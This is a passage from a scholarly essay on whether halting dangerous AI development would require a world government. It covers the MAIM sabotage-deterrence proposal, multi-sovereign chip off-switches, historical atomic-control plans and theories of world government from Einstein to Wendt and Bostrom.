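Rival states could also threaten each other's AI projects directly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force, so they want states to make the threat themselves. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage a country's AI project if it makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI.

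Under MAIM, each state would spy on the others' AI projects and make clear what would provoke it, such as a fleet of AIs designing their successors with hardly any human involvement. The first responses might be cyberattacks or interference with chip supplies, and a state that felt gravely threatened could eventually fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think sabotage is feasible because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and because most laboratories have poor security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds, so in their view it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

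Several critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that it assumes rivals can notice dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protecting itself. They expect the dangerous phase of automated research to last months or years, not the days or weeks that another critic fears. They also hope to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

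A later paper, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, proposes combining sabotage with a central institution. Under its Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few facilities and supervise AI development there. The organisation could punish a disobedient member by cutting off its access to advanced models and, in the most serious cases, to compute in general. Member states would keep two means of enforcement independent of the organisation.

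One is a remote off-switch for the chips, which a minority of members could use together. The proposal's illustrative threshold is around 30 per cent, though it might be higher and could even exceed half. At that 30 per cent threshold, any 30 states in an organisation of 100 could shut down a project, so a government that wanted to protect one would need at least 71 states to leave it running. The other is military. The organisation would build its facilities far from cities so that, in extreme cases, a single state could destroy one without killing many people. A capable state could therefore stop the organisation itself if someone captured it.

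If this worked, premise 2 would be false, because a large enough minority could stop a project in the strongest state without any body above that state. Each government would also remain free to decide when to use force, a freedom that a world state in Wendt's sense would take away.

The design has drawbacks. A low threshold protects the world from a reckless majority, but it also lets 30 states threaten to switch off everyone's computers to get something else they want. Somebody could build chips without off-switches, so the final sanction against a great power would be a missile strike on a country with nuclear weapons. The central organisation would control most of the world's frontier compute, and the proposal is not presented as removing every worry about concentrated power. These problems might worry governments that dislike the idea of a world government.

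Premise 2 is therefore too strong. The strongest state must either be willing to stop or be made to stop, but a group of other states could be able to make it. The critics have a stronger case if they say that such arrangements would be less reliable than a superior power. A supporter would then have to argue that these arrangements are reliable enough.

### Power over one thing and power over everything

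According to premise 3, a body that could overrule the strongest state on AI could also overrule it on taxes, religion or anything else. Whether this is true depends on how fungible power is, meaning how easily one kind of power can be converted into another.

Baldwin thought that students of world politics exaggerated how easily power in one area can be used in another. Money is highly fungible, so the owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory. Politics has nothing like money, so a country that can deter a nuclear attack may be unable to turn that ability into leadership of the developing world. American nuclear-armed bombers did not help to rescue the *Pueblo*, a US Navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. When a strong country fails to get its way, people usually say that it used its power badly. Baldwin suggested that it may instead have had the wrong kind of power for what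 it was trying to do.

He therefore insists that any claim about power should specify who is trying to get whom to do what. An agency that can switch off data centres can make a government stop training an AI model. But it has no tax collectors or judges, and being able to switch off data centres would not help it run schools. Such a body would have a great deal of power over AI, but premise 3 would need a further reason to think it had power over everything else.

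The agency could use its power over AI to blackmail countries on other matters, for example by threatening to switch off a country's data centres unless it changed its tax laws. On Baldwin's account of dependence, the more a country would lose by going without its data centres, the stronger the threat would be. Most countries could do without frontier AI today, with some difficulty. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on it, losing it might be intolerable, and control over compute would become much more like control over money. Baldwin accepts that some resources are more fungible than others, and he expects a reputation for credible threats to be among the more fungible.

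A body that could defeat the strongest state's army would have more general power than one that only controlled chips. Even so, the abstract of *Power Analysis and World Politics* criticises treating military strength as the "ultimate" basis of power. Baldwin's main example is Vietnam, where the United States had far more weapons than its opponents and still could not achieve its goals. This is a reason for caution about premise 3, but it may not offer much comfort, since people in a country at the mercy of a foreign army would not feel free just because the army was bad at winning them over.

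Premise 3 is most plausible for a sole-developer body. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* argues that the treaties against nuclear proliferation restricted only the means of destruction, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict "the means of invention itself". The owner of a superintelligence could use it to develop weapons, medicine or propaganda. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access could quickly develop weapons that let it dominate its rivals. Such a lead, a decisive strategic advantage, would presumably be just as useful to an international body.

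Baldwin says analysts should assume that power is specific to its setting until they find evidence that it isn't. By that rule, critics of a body that could halt AI development still have to show how its control over AI would spread to other matters, while supporters of a body that would be the sole developer of frontier AI have to explain why its power wouldn't spread.

### Power and the right to rule

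Premise 4 equates being able to prevail with governing. The American army could probably overpower Congress, but it does not govern the United States. Its officers believe they should obey civilians, and its soldiers might not follow a general who tried to seize power. A global agency might likewise be able to prevail on any matter but never try to.

Weber and Wendt also require that people accept a state's force as rightful, so premise 4 is false if we take it strictly. Critics can easily fix this by concluding only that the body would be a de facto world government. The argument then depends on whether such a body must overrule the strongest state, and whether it could then do so on every issue.

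### How a narrow body might grow

Some critics expect the body to start small and grow into a world government. Hanson observes that many regulatory agencies have slowly widened their scope, even when neither public opinion nor the relevant technology was changing. Because no clear line separates AI from other software, he sees a real risk that an AI agency would end up regulating most software and hardware. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, set out in *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, includes some growth in its design. It would confine research above a certain amount of compute to supervised facilities, and would lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less compute.

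Courts can expand an organisation's reach by recognising implied powers, which its founding treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its job. In 1948 an extremist group in Jerusalem murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator. The UN Charter did not mention whether the organisation could claim compensation, so the UN asked the International Court of Justice. The Court advised in 1949 that it could, because the UN must have the powers essential to its duties. Lawyers for an AI agency might similarly argue that it could not prevent dangerous AI without inspecting chip factories, and later that it could not do so without reading researchers' messages.

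This reasoning has limits. The World Health Organization asked the same court whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, and in 1996 the judges refused to answer. They accepted that the organisation could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but not that the legality of using them was within its remit. Implied powers only give an organisation new means of pursuing its existing purposes. How much this would constrain an AI body depends on how its founders define its purpose, and "preventing catastrophic risks from AI" could cover a great deal.

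The political scientist Ernst Haas described a different process in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). When countries put one industry under a common authority, they find that they can't run it well without bringing in related matters. Companies, trade unions and parties start to lobby the authority and come to want more from it. Haas called this tendency spillover and studied it in the European Coal and Steel Community.

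France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Community's treaty in 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, could bind coal and steel companies directly. A council of national ministers had to approve some of its most important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. Coal and steel were closely connected with transport costs, wages, taxes and other fuels, which remained under national control. In 1957 the same six countries agreed to create a common market for nearly all goods and a separate atomic energy community, Euratom. They merged the executives of the three communities in 1967, expanded majority voting in the 1980s, and founded the European Union with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. In about forty years, an authority over two industries had led to a union that makes law on hundreds of subjects. Most of its members now share a currency.

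This is the best example the critics have, but the member states granted these powers in new treaties, each of which every member had to ratify. The High Authority seized none of them. Members could also refuse. The French parliament blocked a plan for a European army in 1954, and seventy years later the Union still depends on its members for soldiers. In 1959 the governments refused the High Authority emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the Community in 1950, openly called it a first step towards a European federation. Haas himself came to doubt that his theory could predict much, and in 1975 he published a book on its obsolescence.

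Many international bodies have hardly grown beyond their original task. The commission that the Congress of Vienna set up in 1815 for navigation on the Rhine still does that job, and the Universal Postal Union has coordinated the mail since 1874. Euratom is a more telling case, because the same governments founded it on the same day as the common market and gave it legal ownership of special nuclear materials, but it stayed narrow because they preferred to run their own nuclear programmes. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a precedent. The protocol bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members later added some gases that warm the climate, but it has not become an environmental government.

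AI probably offers more scope for spillover than letters or river barges, since it may affect almost every industry. But European history suggests that a body grows when its members want it to. An AI agency would probably grow slowly if it needed every member's consent for each new power, but it might grow much faster than the High Authority did if it could widen its mandate by majority vote or decide for itself what counted as dangerous AI.

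### Too weak or too strong

Critics often argue that the international body would be either too weak to stop AI everywhere or strong enough to rule the world. Chatham House gives some support to the first worry when it says that international institutions "lack enforcement power". Belrose's warning about global tyranny expresses the second. The two complaints are consistent as long as they are about different possible bodies.

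Critics who say a weaker body must fail have to show that nobody anywhere can be left free to build dangerous AI (premise 1) and that only a body able to overrule the strongest state can ensure this (premise 2). To show that a stronger body would rule, they need premise 3 and the repaired version of premise 4. A body could avoid both failing and ruling if states hold back from building dangerous AI partly out of fear, if they can police each other, or if power over chips does not grow into wider power. Such a body would leave some risk of catastrophe and some risk of abuse, and people would have to decide whether they preferred that to the alternatives.

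The gap between the power needed to stop AI and the power needed to rule may also shrink. As dangerous AI becomes easier to build, a body with the same powers will be less able to prevent it. As economies come to depend on AI, that body's control over compute will give it more influence over everything else. An agency that could stop AI but not rule in 2027 might be able to rule by 2040 and no longer be able to stop AI.

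## World-state theories from the atomic bomb to today

The argument that stopping AI everywhere takes a world state closely resembles one that scientists and philosophers made about the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Fifty governments signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Problem of World Government*, a law journal note published soon after the war, pointed out that these governments had deliberately limited the new organisation to fit the politics of the day. By the time the Charter came into force in October 1945, many people thought the bomb had made those politics too dangerous to continue.

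### Einstein, Russell and the bomb

Albert Einstein proposed a world government in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it and hand over all their armed forces to it. It would control military matters, and its only other power would be to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, since he thought such oppression led to war. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, because it did not have the bomb and had the most reason to be suspicious. Einstein said he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more.

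This government would have dealt with very few subjects, but because one of them was organised violence, it would still have been a world state by Wendt's definition. Einstein saw little hope of controlling the bomb while countries went on preparing for war with each other. In 1947 he added that if the Soviet Union refused to join, the other countries should found a partial world government that covered at least two-thirds of the world's industry and remained open to Soviet membership. Four Soviet scientists replied in an open letter that world government was a cover for American capitalists who wanted to dominate the world.

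The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a similar monopoly on force but doubted that Stalin would agree to it. Between 1945 and 1948 he urged the United States and its allies to invite the Soviet Union into an international authority over atomic weapons, and to threaten war if it refused, while only the Americans had the bomb. Campbell Craig writes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that Russell concluded global government had become immediately necessary and that the only way to get it was to wage war on the Soviet Union. Russell seems mostly to have expected the threat to be enough, but it could work only if the Soviet Union believed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly that his plan relied on.

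In *The Atomic Issue*, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) explained that giving the secret of the bomb to an international commission, as some people hoped to do, was impossible because only a fraction of the process was secret. Physicists had known the underlying principles for decades. An international body would therefore have to control something harder to copy than knowledge, such as uranium and the factories that processed it.

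### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to design such a body. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the committee's consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, begins by rejecting a system based on inspection alone. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with them. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want careers as policemen.

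The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run the plants that separated uranium or produced plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that nobody else could surprise it with a discovery. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The Authority's monopoly on dangerous work would make inspection much easier, because any separation plant it didn't own would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

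The Authority would have been a sole-developer body for atomic energy, but the report gave it no army and no power to punish. Instead, the consultants wanted to spread its plants among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have plants of their own. The final safeguard was that frightened governments could start making bombs again. Some American writers of the time called this kind of authority a limited world government, but it would have left every country with its army and its right to go to war.

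President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch thought a law without penalties was worthless. The plan he announced on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority's control over dangerous activities and its right to inspect, and added swift and certain punishment for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only after the system of control was working.

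Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other signatories would have to decide whether to go to war, and the treaty's wording would not make that war easier to win. He seems to have been right, and the clause antagonised the Soviet Union, whose agreement Baruch most needed.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. Under it, governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, in an organisation where most members usually sided with the United States. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviets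 were doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could block the plan with its veto in the Security Council.

Craig writes that the Baruch Plan was quietly intended to clear the way for the United States and the Soviet Union to go on making bombs. This may be true of some of Baruch's circle, though Lilienthal and Oppenheimer appear to have been sincere. Stalin had also made his own bomb project an urgent priority in August 1945 and might have refused any plan, so it's hard to tell whether a better one would have succeeded. But the quarrel over who should disarm first could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. A government takes a great risk if it gives up a decisive weapon before the common authority is reliable, but the authority can't become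 reliable until governments give up the weapon. States that handed their most advanced AI projects to an international body would face the same difficulty.

### Niebuhr on the missing community

In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, Niebuhr argued that the campaigners had misunderstood where governments get their authority. They imagined that countries could sign a contract, set up a government with enough police, and live in peace under it. Niebuhr thought that most people obey laws because their community broadly accepts those laws as just, and that a government can use force effectively only against the few who don't. In his view, a world government would have to hold together people who shared no such idea of justice, so it would lack the willing obedience that a government's powers depend on.

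Supporters of world government often pointed to the American constitution of 1787 as proof that separate states could found a government by agreement. Niebuhr replied that those states were already a community and had fought a war together. In an article in *The Nation*, quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he wrote that all human communities had a long history of "organic cohesion" before they began to alter it consciously. He also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was explicitly anti-Russian, which made it a poor basis for a community meant to include the Russians.

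Niebuhr did not think the goal foolish. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he had called the world community "mankind's final possibility and impossibility". Some other Protestant writers hoped to pursue world government and world community together. *World Government vs. World Community* (Fagley, 2021; first published in 1946) describes them as the twin long-term aims of the churches' plans for world order.

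Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist who shared many of Niebuhr's views, supported the argument with figures on civil war. Of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, 28 per cent were civil wars, fought in places that already had a government. He feared that a world state without a world community would be a totalitarian monster that civil wars would tear apart.

Niebuhr's argument is weaker where governments have created communities. When Italy became a single kingdom in 1861, only a small minority of its people spoke Italian in daily life, and the state's schools and army did much to turn the rest into Italians. But this took generations, and few campaigners for world government in 1949 thought they had that long.

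An agency with power over one technology would need much less of a community than a world state would. Governments that agree on almost nothing else have jointly banned chemical weapons. Niebuhr's objection becomes more serious when the agency has to punish a powerful member, because people would have to risk their lives for a decision that foreigners helped to make. He also noted that peoples have often united against a common enemy, but never simply because they feared each other. If this is right, a treaty on AI will be easier to sustain if governments see AI itself as the danger than if each mainly fears that a rival will control it.

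Around 1960, after the invention of thermonuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, Niebuhr and Morgenthau both came to think that a world state had become logically necessary. According to Craig, neither could say how to create one. They had given no reason to think that the community it depended on had grown, and they also believed that nobody could achieve it.

### Eighty years without a world state

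Nobody founded a world government, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The claim that civilisation could not survive even a few decades of sovereign states with atomic bombs was wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil.

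Countries achieved this with a system like the one the Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments may own enrichment plants and reactors as long as they let inspectors check them. The report's consultants had foreseen the weaknesses of this system. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world survived these failures because one more country with a few bombs is a serious danger but not the end of civilisation. A system that failed this often would be useless for a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time someone evaded the rules.

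Luck may also explain part of the record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over what Craig considers a relatively small issue that did not affect the basic security of either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, which makes them weak evidence for which is closer to the truth. A very high risk is hard to believe, though, because at 10 per cent a year the chance would be about 0.02 per cent.

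The difference between the two lower figures matters over longer periods. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another two centuries is about 13 per cent. People who still want a world government to prevent nuclear war can argue that Einstein and Russell overstated the urgency but were right that deterrence cannot last for ever.

Deterrence also depends on features of nuclear weapons that other technologies may lack. A leader who orders a nuclear attack knows roughly what it will do and how the enemy will respond. Someone who causes a catastrophe by building AI carelessly may expect no harm, and the threat of retaliation doesn't prevent mistakes. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a stolen copy of an AI model. On the other hand, governments that came to fear superintelligence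 as Yudkowsky and Soares do might want it less than they wanted the bomb.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant rejected the idea of a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose their vigour as a government's territory grows, and that a government of the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" which, after crushing whatever was good in its subjects, would collapse into anarchy. His position was not entirely settled. Wendt points out that in a 1784 essay Kant seemed to favour a federation with powers of enforcement, and that he later presented a purely voluntary federation as second best.

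Wendt thinks technology has answered part of Kant's objection, because a government can now exercise power over the whole planet. In a talk from a debate with Wendt, *What's Wrong With a World State*, Burns (2015) replies that Kant's deepest concern was that people would no longer govern themselves, and that technology makes this loss of self-government more likely. Burns seems to be right. Fast communications let a distant government enforce its laws more vigorously, but they also let it watch people more closely without giving voters any more influence over it.

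Burns also argues that people learn courage, honesty and generosity from national traditions, and that a world state would have to wear those traditions away to keep its peoples from quarrelling. Whatever its merits against a full world state, this argument has little force against an agency that deals with a single technology, because a ban on certain machines would leave schools, churches and national holidays alone.

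Wendt regards the present system as despotic too, since powerful countries answer to nobody for the foreigners they kill. But the victims of a foreign power can sometimes get help from a third country, and people living under a tyrant can flee abroad. Nobody could do either under a tyrannical world state, which is why Craig calls Kant's concern deeply important, though he does not think it decisive.

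The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues, and Craig agrees, that a world government could remain small and would lack the best excuse for tyranny, because it would have no foreign enemies. Governments have usually pointed to such enemies to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent.

This reassurance may not apply to a body whose purpose is to prevent dangerous AI. Its enemies would be inside its territory, and it could never be sure it had found them all. Because a hidden laboratory might exist anywhere, its officials could justify searches and surveillance for as long as the danger lasted. A narrow agency might therefore interfere with less of life than a world state would, but have less reason to relax its searches and surveillance over time.

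### Waltz and the fight for control

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, expected a world government to cause conflict even before it began work. Realists think that states have to look after their own security because no higher authority will. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that a central authority can protect its members only if they give it the means to do so, and that the more power it has, the more they have to gain by controlling it. If states with little in common saw a world government coming, each would fear that its rivals would capture it, so the prospect would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

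The dispute over the Baruch Plan fits this well. The Soviet Union did not want to put its atomic industry under an organisation in which the Americans usually had a majority, and Washington probably would not have accepted a Soviet majority either. The only reason the two sides did not go to war over control of the Authority is that negotiations failed before it was created.

It is less clear that anyone would fight for control of a world authority. Starting a world civil war makes sense only if someone can win it, and a war between nuclear powers would probably ruin everyone. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons made governments more cautious, and in 1981 he argued that their slow spread might do more good than harm. His view implies that great powers would probably compete for control of the authority in less dangerous ways, such as bribing its officials, filling its offices with loyal staff,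 or threatening to stop funding it.

Founders can also reduce what anyone would gain by capturing the body. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the atomic plants among many countries so that no government could seize them all. Whoever captured an agency that only inspects data centres and reports violations could use it mainly to hide their own projects. Whoever captured an agency that owned the world's only superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. Waltz's argument is therefore much stronger against a body that is the sole developer of frontier AI than against one that only halts development. It also implies that the most dangerous time would be before the sole developer finished its first powerful system, when a government that expected a rival to gain control of the body would have the most reason to stop the project.

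### The revival after the Cold War

Campaigns for world government had nearly disappeared by the time Waltz was writing. According to Craig, scholars took the idea up again after the Cold War, mostly because of collective action problems. Every country would benefit if someone slowed climate change or stopped a massacre, but each would rather leave the work to others, so too little gets done. An authority that could make them all contribute would solve this. Craig groups supporters of stronger international agencies with supporters of a world state, so the revival he describes was partly a revival of support for something much milder than world government.

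Some American writers wanted the United States to keep order instead. Craig thought the Iraq war had discredited this plan, because the war turned allies as well as enemies against American leadership. But he expected interest in world government to fade if a power such as China rose quickly enough to balance the United States and start another Cold War. Relations between the two countries have since moved in that direction.

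### Deudney's third option

Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) is, in Craig's judgement, the fullest recent vision of a formal world government. Deudney starts from how much violence people can do to each other, and how quickly. Independent countries can protect themselves tolerably well when an army needs months to conquer a neighbour, but once their neighbours can destroy them in an afternoon, they have to choose between some kind of common government and eventual ruin. Tribes and fiefdoms faced a similar choice when weapons improved, and in his view they often merged. Nuclear weapons have now made separate countries unsafe everywhere.

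Deudney accepts that people may choose badly and put up with anarchy until a nuclear war happens. Scholars of international relations usually distinguish anarchy, in which nobody is above the states, from hierarchy, in which somebody is. Deudney adds a second alternative to anarchy, "negarchy", in which the members restrain one another and any authority they share. He considers hierarchy, like anarchy, a threat to people's safety, because a ruler strong enough to protect them can also kill them.

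Deudney's main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The federal government had only a small army, the states kept their own militias, and the constitution divided power so that no official could take all of it. The states were not united by conquest or ruled by a king. Deudney thinks arms control could restrain nuclear powers in a comparable way, by making it hard for any leader to use the weapons suddenly or alone.

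The example is also the best objection to the theory. The American arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, because the restraints could not settle the quarrel over slavery. The states also had a common language and had just won a war together. Most large countries instead grew by conquest, and the conquerors imposed their own language and law. Deudney's history of political units merging for safety looks less encouraging if most of those mergers were conquests.

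For a body that controls one dangerous technology, though, mutual restraint is practical. Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a minority of states could switch off an AI project run by the central organisation, which is a form of negarchy. If the computers keep running until the members agree to stop them, a government can protect a dangerous project by refusing its consent. It is much safer against catastrophe to let the computers run only while enough members agree, because disagreement then stops the project, but this also lets a few governments hold up useful work. To find hidden projects that have no such switch, the members would still need inspectors who could act without waiting for everyone's permission.

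### Wendt's five stages

Wendt goes further than Deudney and argues that a world state is inevitable, probably within 100 to 200 years. He sees two forces pushing towards it. People and countries want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will eventually resist any order that denies them this. Meanwhile, countries that fear each other keep improving their weapons, which makes fighting over recognition more and more destructive. In his account, international politics moves through five stages, as each arrangement runs into problems that only a closer union can solve.

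| Stage | How states treat each other | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System of states | As enemies without rights | The strong conquer the weak and face revolts, or equals wear each other out |
| 2. Society of states | As rivals with a right to exist, who still fight limited wars | Wars grow more destructive, and people object to dying in them |
| 3. World society | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has a duty to help the victim of a state that turns aggressive |
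| 4. Collective security | They defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm and attack |
| 5. World state | They give up the right to make war on their own | Wendt expects this stage to be stable |

The step from the third stage to the fourth shows how the process is supposed to work. Suppose countries A and B live in peace and have stopped guarding their border, and country C then threatens B. If C conquered B, A would have an enemy on that border again, so A has a reason to defend B even though nobody has threatened A. Countries that notice this and form lasting alliances will survive more often than those that don't.

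The last step is the hardest to explain, because the strongest countries have the most freedom to lose. Wendt expects them to give up that freedom when weaker countries and terrorist groups acquire weapons that can hurt them badly. A great power would then have to choose between facing growing threats from people it refuses to treat as equals and accepting a common law that binds it too. He cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states when he wrote. The number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent, but Wendt thinks this supports his theory, since people will willingly join a larger community only after others have recognised their own.

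Wendt allows for setbacks. If Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, he argues, their subjects would either have broken away or won recognition as equals, and the process would have resumed. The theory is therefore very hard to refute, because any move away from a world state can count as temporary. It also requires that every setback leave survivors to start again. A war or an accident that destroyed civilisation would end the process for good, and Wendt's own account of ever more destructive weapons gives some reason to expect one.

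Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory leaves no real role for human choice. Wendt helped found constructivism, the school that holds that international politics depends on the ideas people have about it, and was famous for claiming that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon reasons that if states make anarchy what it is, they could make something other than a world state. He would rather ask under what conditions people might choose a world state.

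Wendt had already said that people decide how fast the process moves and which of many routes it takes. In his reply, *Agency, Teleology and the World State*, he adds that thinking about the end of the process makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it, and gives them hope that whole societies can decide their own fate. These may be good effects of believing the theory, but they don't make it more likely to be true. Shannon's argument is stronger, because Wendt shows that states have reasons to move towards a world state, which is far from showing that they will.

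A recent critique of Wendt draws on the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished associations whose members share only rules from those whose members share a purpose. The world state Wendt hopes for would need a common purpose, and people who agree on the words for it may want incompatible things. The critique examines the Security Council between 2012 and 2022. In the first half of that period, Russia, China and the United States agreed on several resolutions, including some on Syria and Libya, and all sides said they were defending the rule of law. But in 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration on international law that stressed the equality of sovereign states and opposed intervention in their internal affairs. They were using the language of world order to defend the sovereignty that a world state would take away. On this view, the conflict between the two kinds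 of order is permanent, and Wendt is wrong to treat it as a passing stage.

Ten years of diplomacy can't refute a forecast about the next two centuries, but they suggest that the founders of an AI agency should be wary of defining its task as a shared purpose such as "keeping humanity safe", since each government could interpret that to suit its own aims. A rule against specific activities would be less open to interpretation, although officials would have to revise it as the technology changed.

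If Wendt is right, an agency with power over one technology would be only a temporary stage. Its members would keep their armies and could withdraw, so the weaker ones would press for firmer protection until the agency became part of a world state. That could happen far too late to deal with the danger from AI, but it might happen sooner if dangerous AI becomes cheap to build. Wendt argues that great powers give up their independence when weaker actors become able to hurt them. If many actors could build dangerous AI, even the strongest country would be unable to protect itself alone, and would have a selfish reason to accept a common authority.

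## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for global governance

Einstein wanted a world government because of a weapon that already existed, whereas Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined the singleton, starts from technologies that nobody has invented yet. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

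### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion people today. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government. He thinks people who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

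The low bar makes the hypothesis easier to believe but a weaker reason for extreme remedies. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, whereas a global tyranny might never end. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject those remedies.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. They also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

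This is broader than anarchy among states, because it also covers states' incomplete control over their own people. Even well-run countries have murders, and a world government that could not prevent them would leave part of the problem unsolved.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The paper's first thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. The government might have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why and worked out the secret. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

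Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if it killed them, will probably devastate civilisation with it. The remedy is preventive policing, because threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Each state could in principle police its own territory. But if a single attack could kill billions, one state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone, so global governance would also be needed to make that state comply.

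Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario involves only governments. During the Cold War, each superpower expected devastating retaliation if it attacked, partly because strategists widely believed that no surprise attack could destroy the other side's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have survived fairly well while the other lost everything, so each might have attacked for fear that the other was about to. This is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. The remedy is global governance. Better policing at home does not help when the government is the danger, and it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

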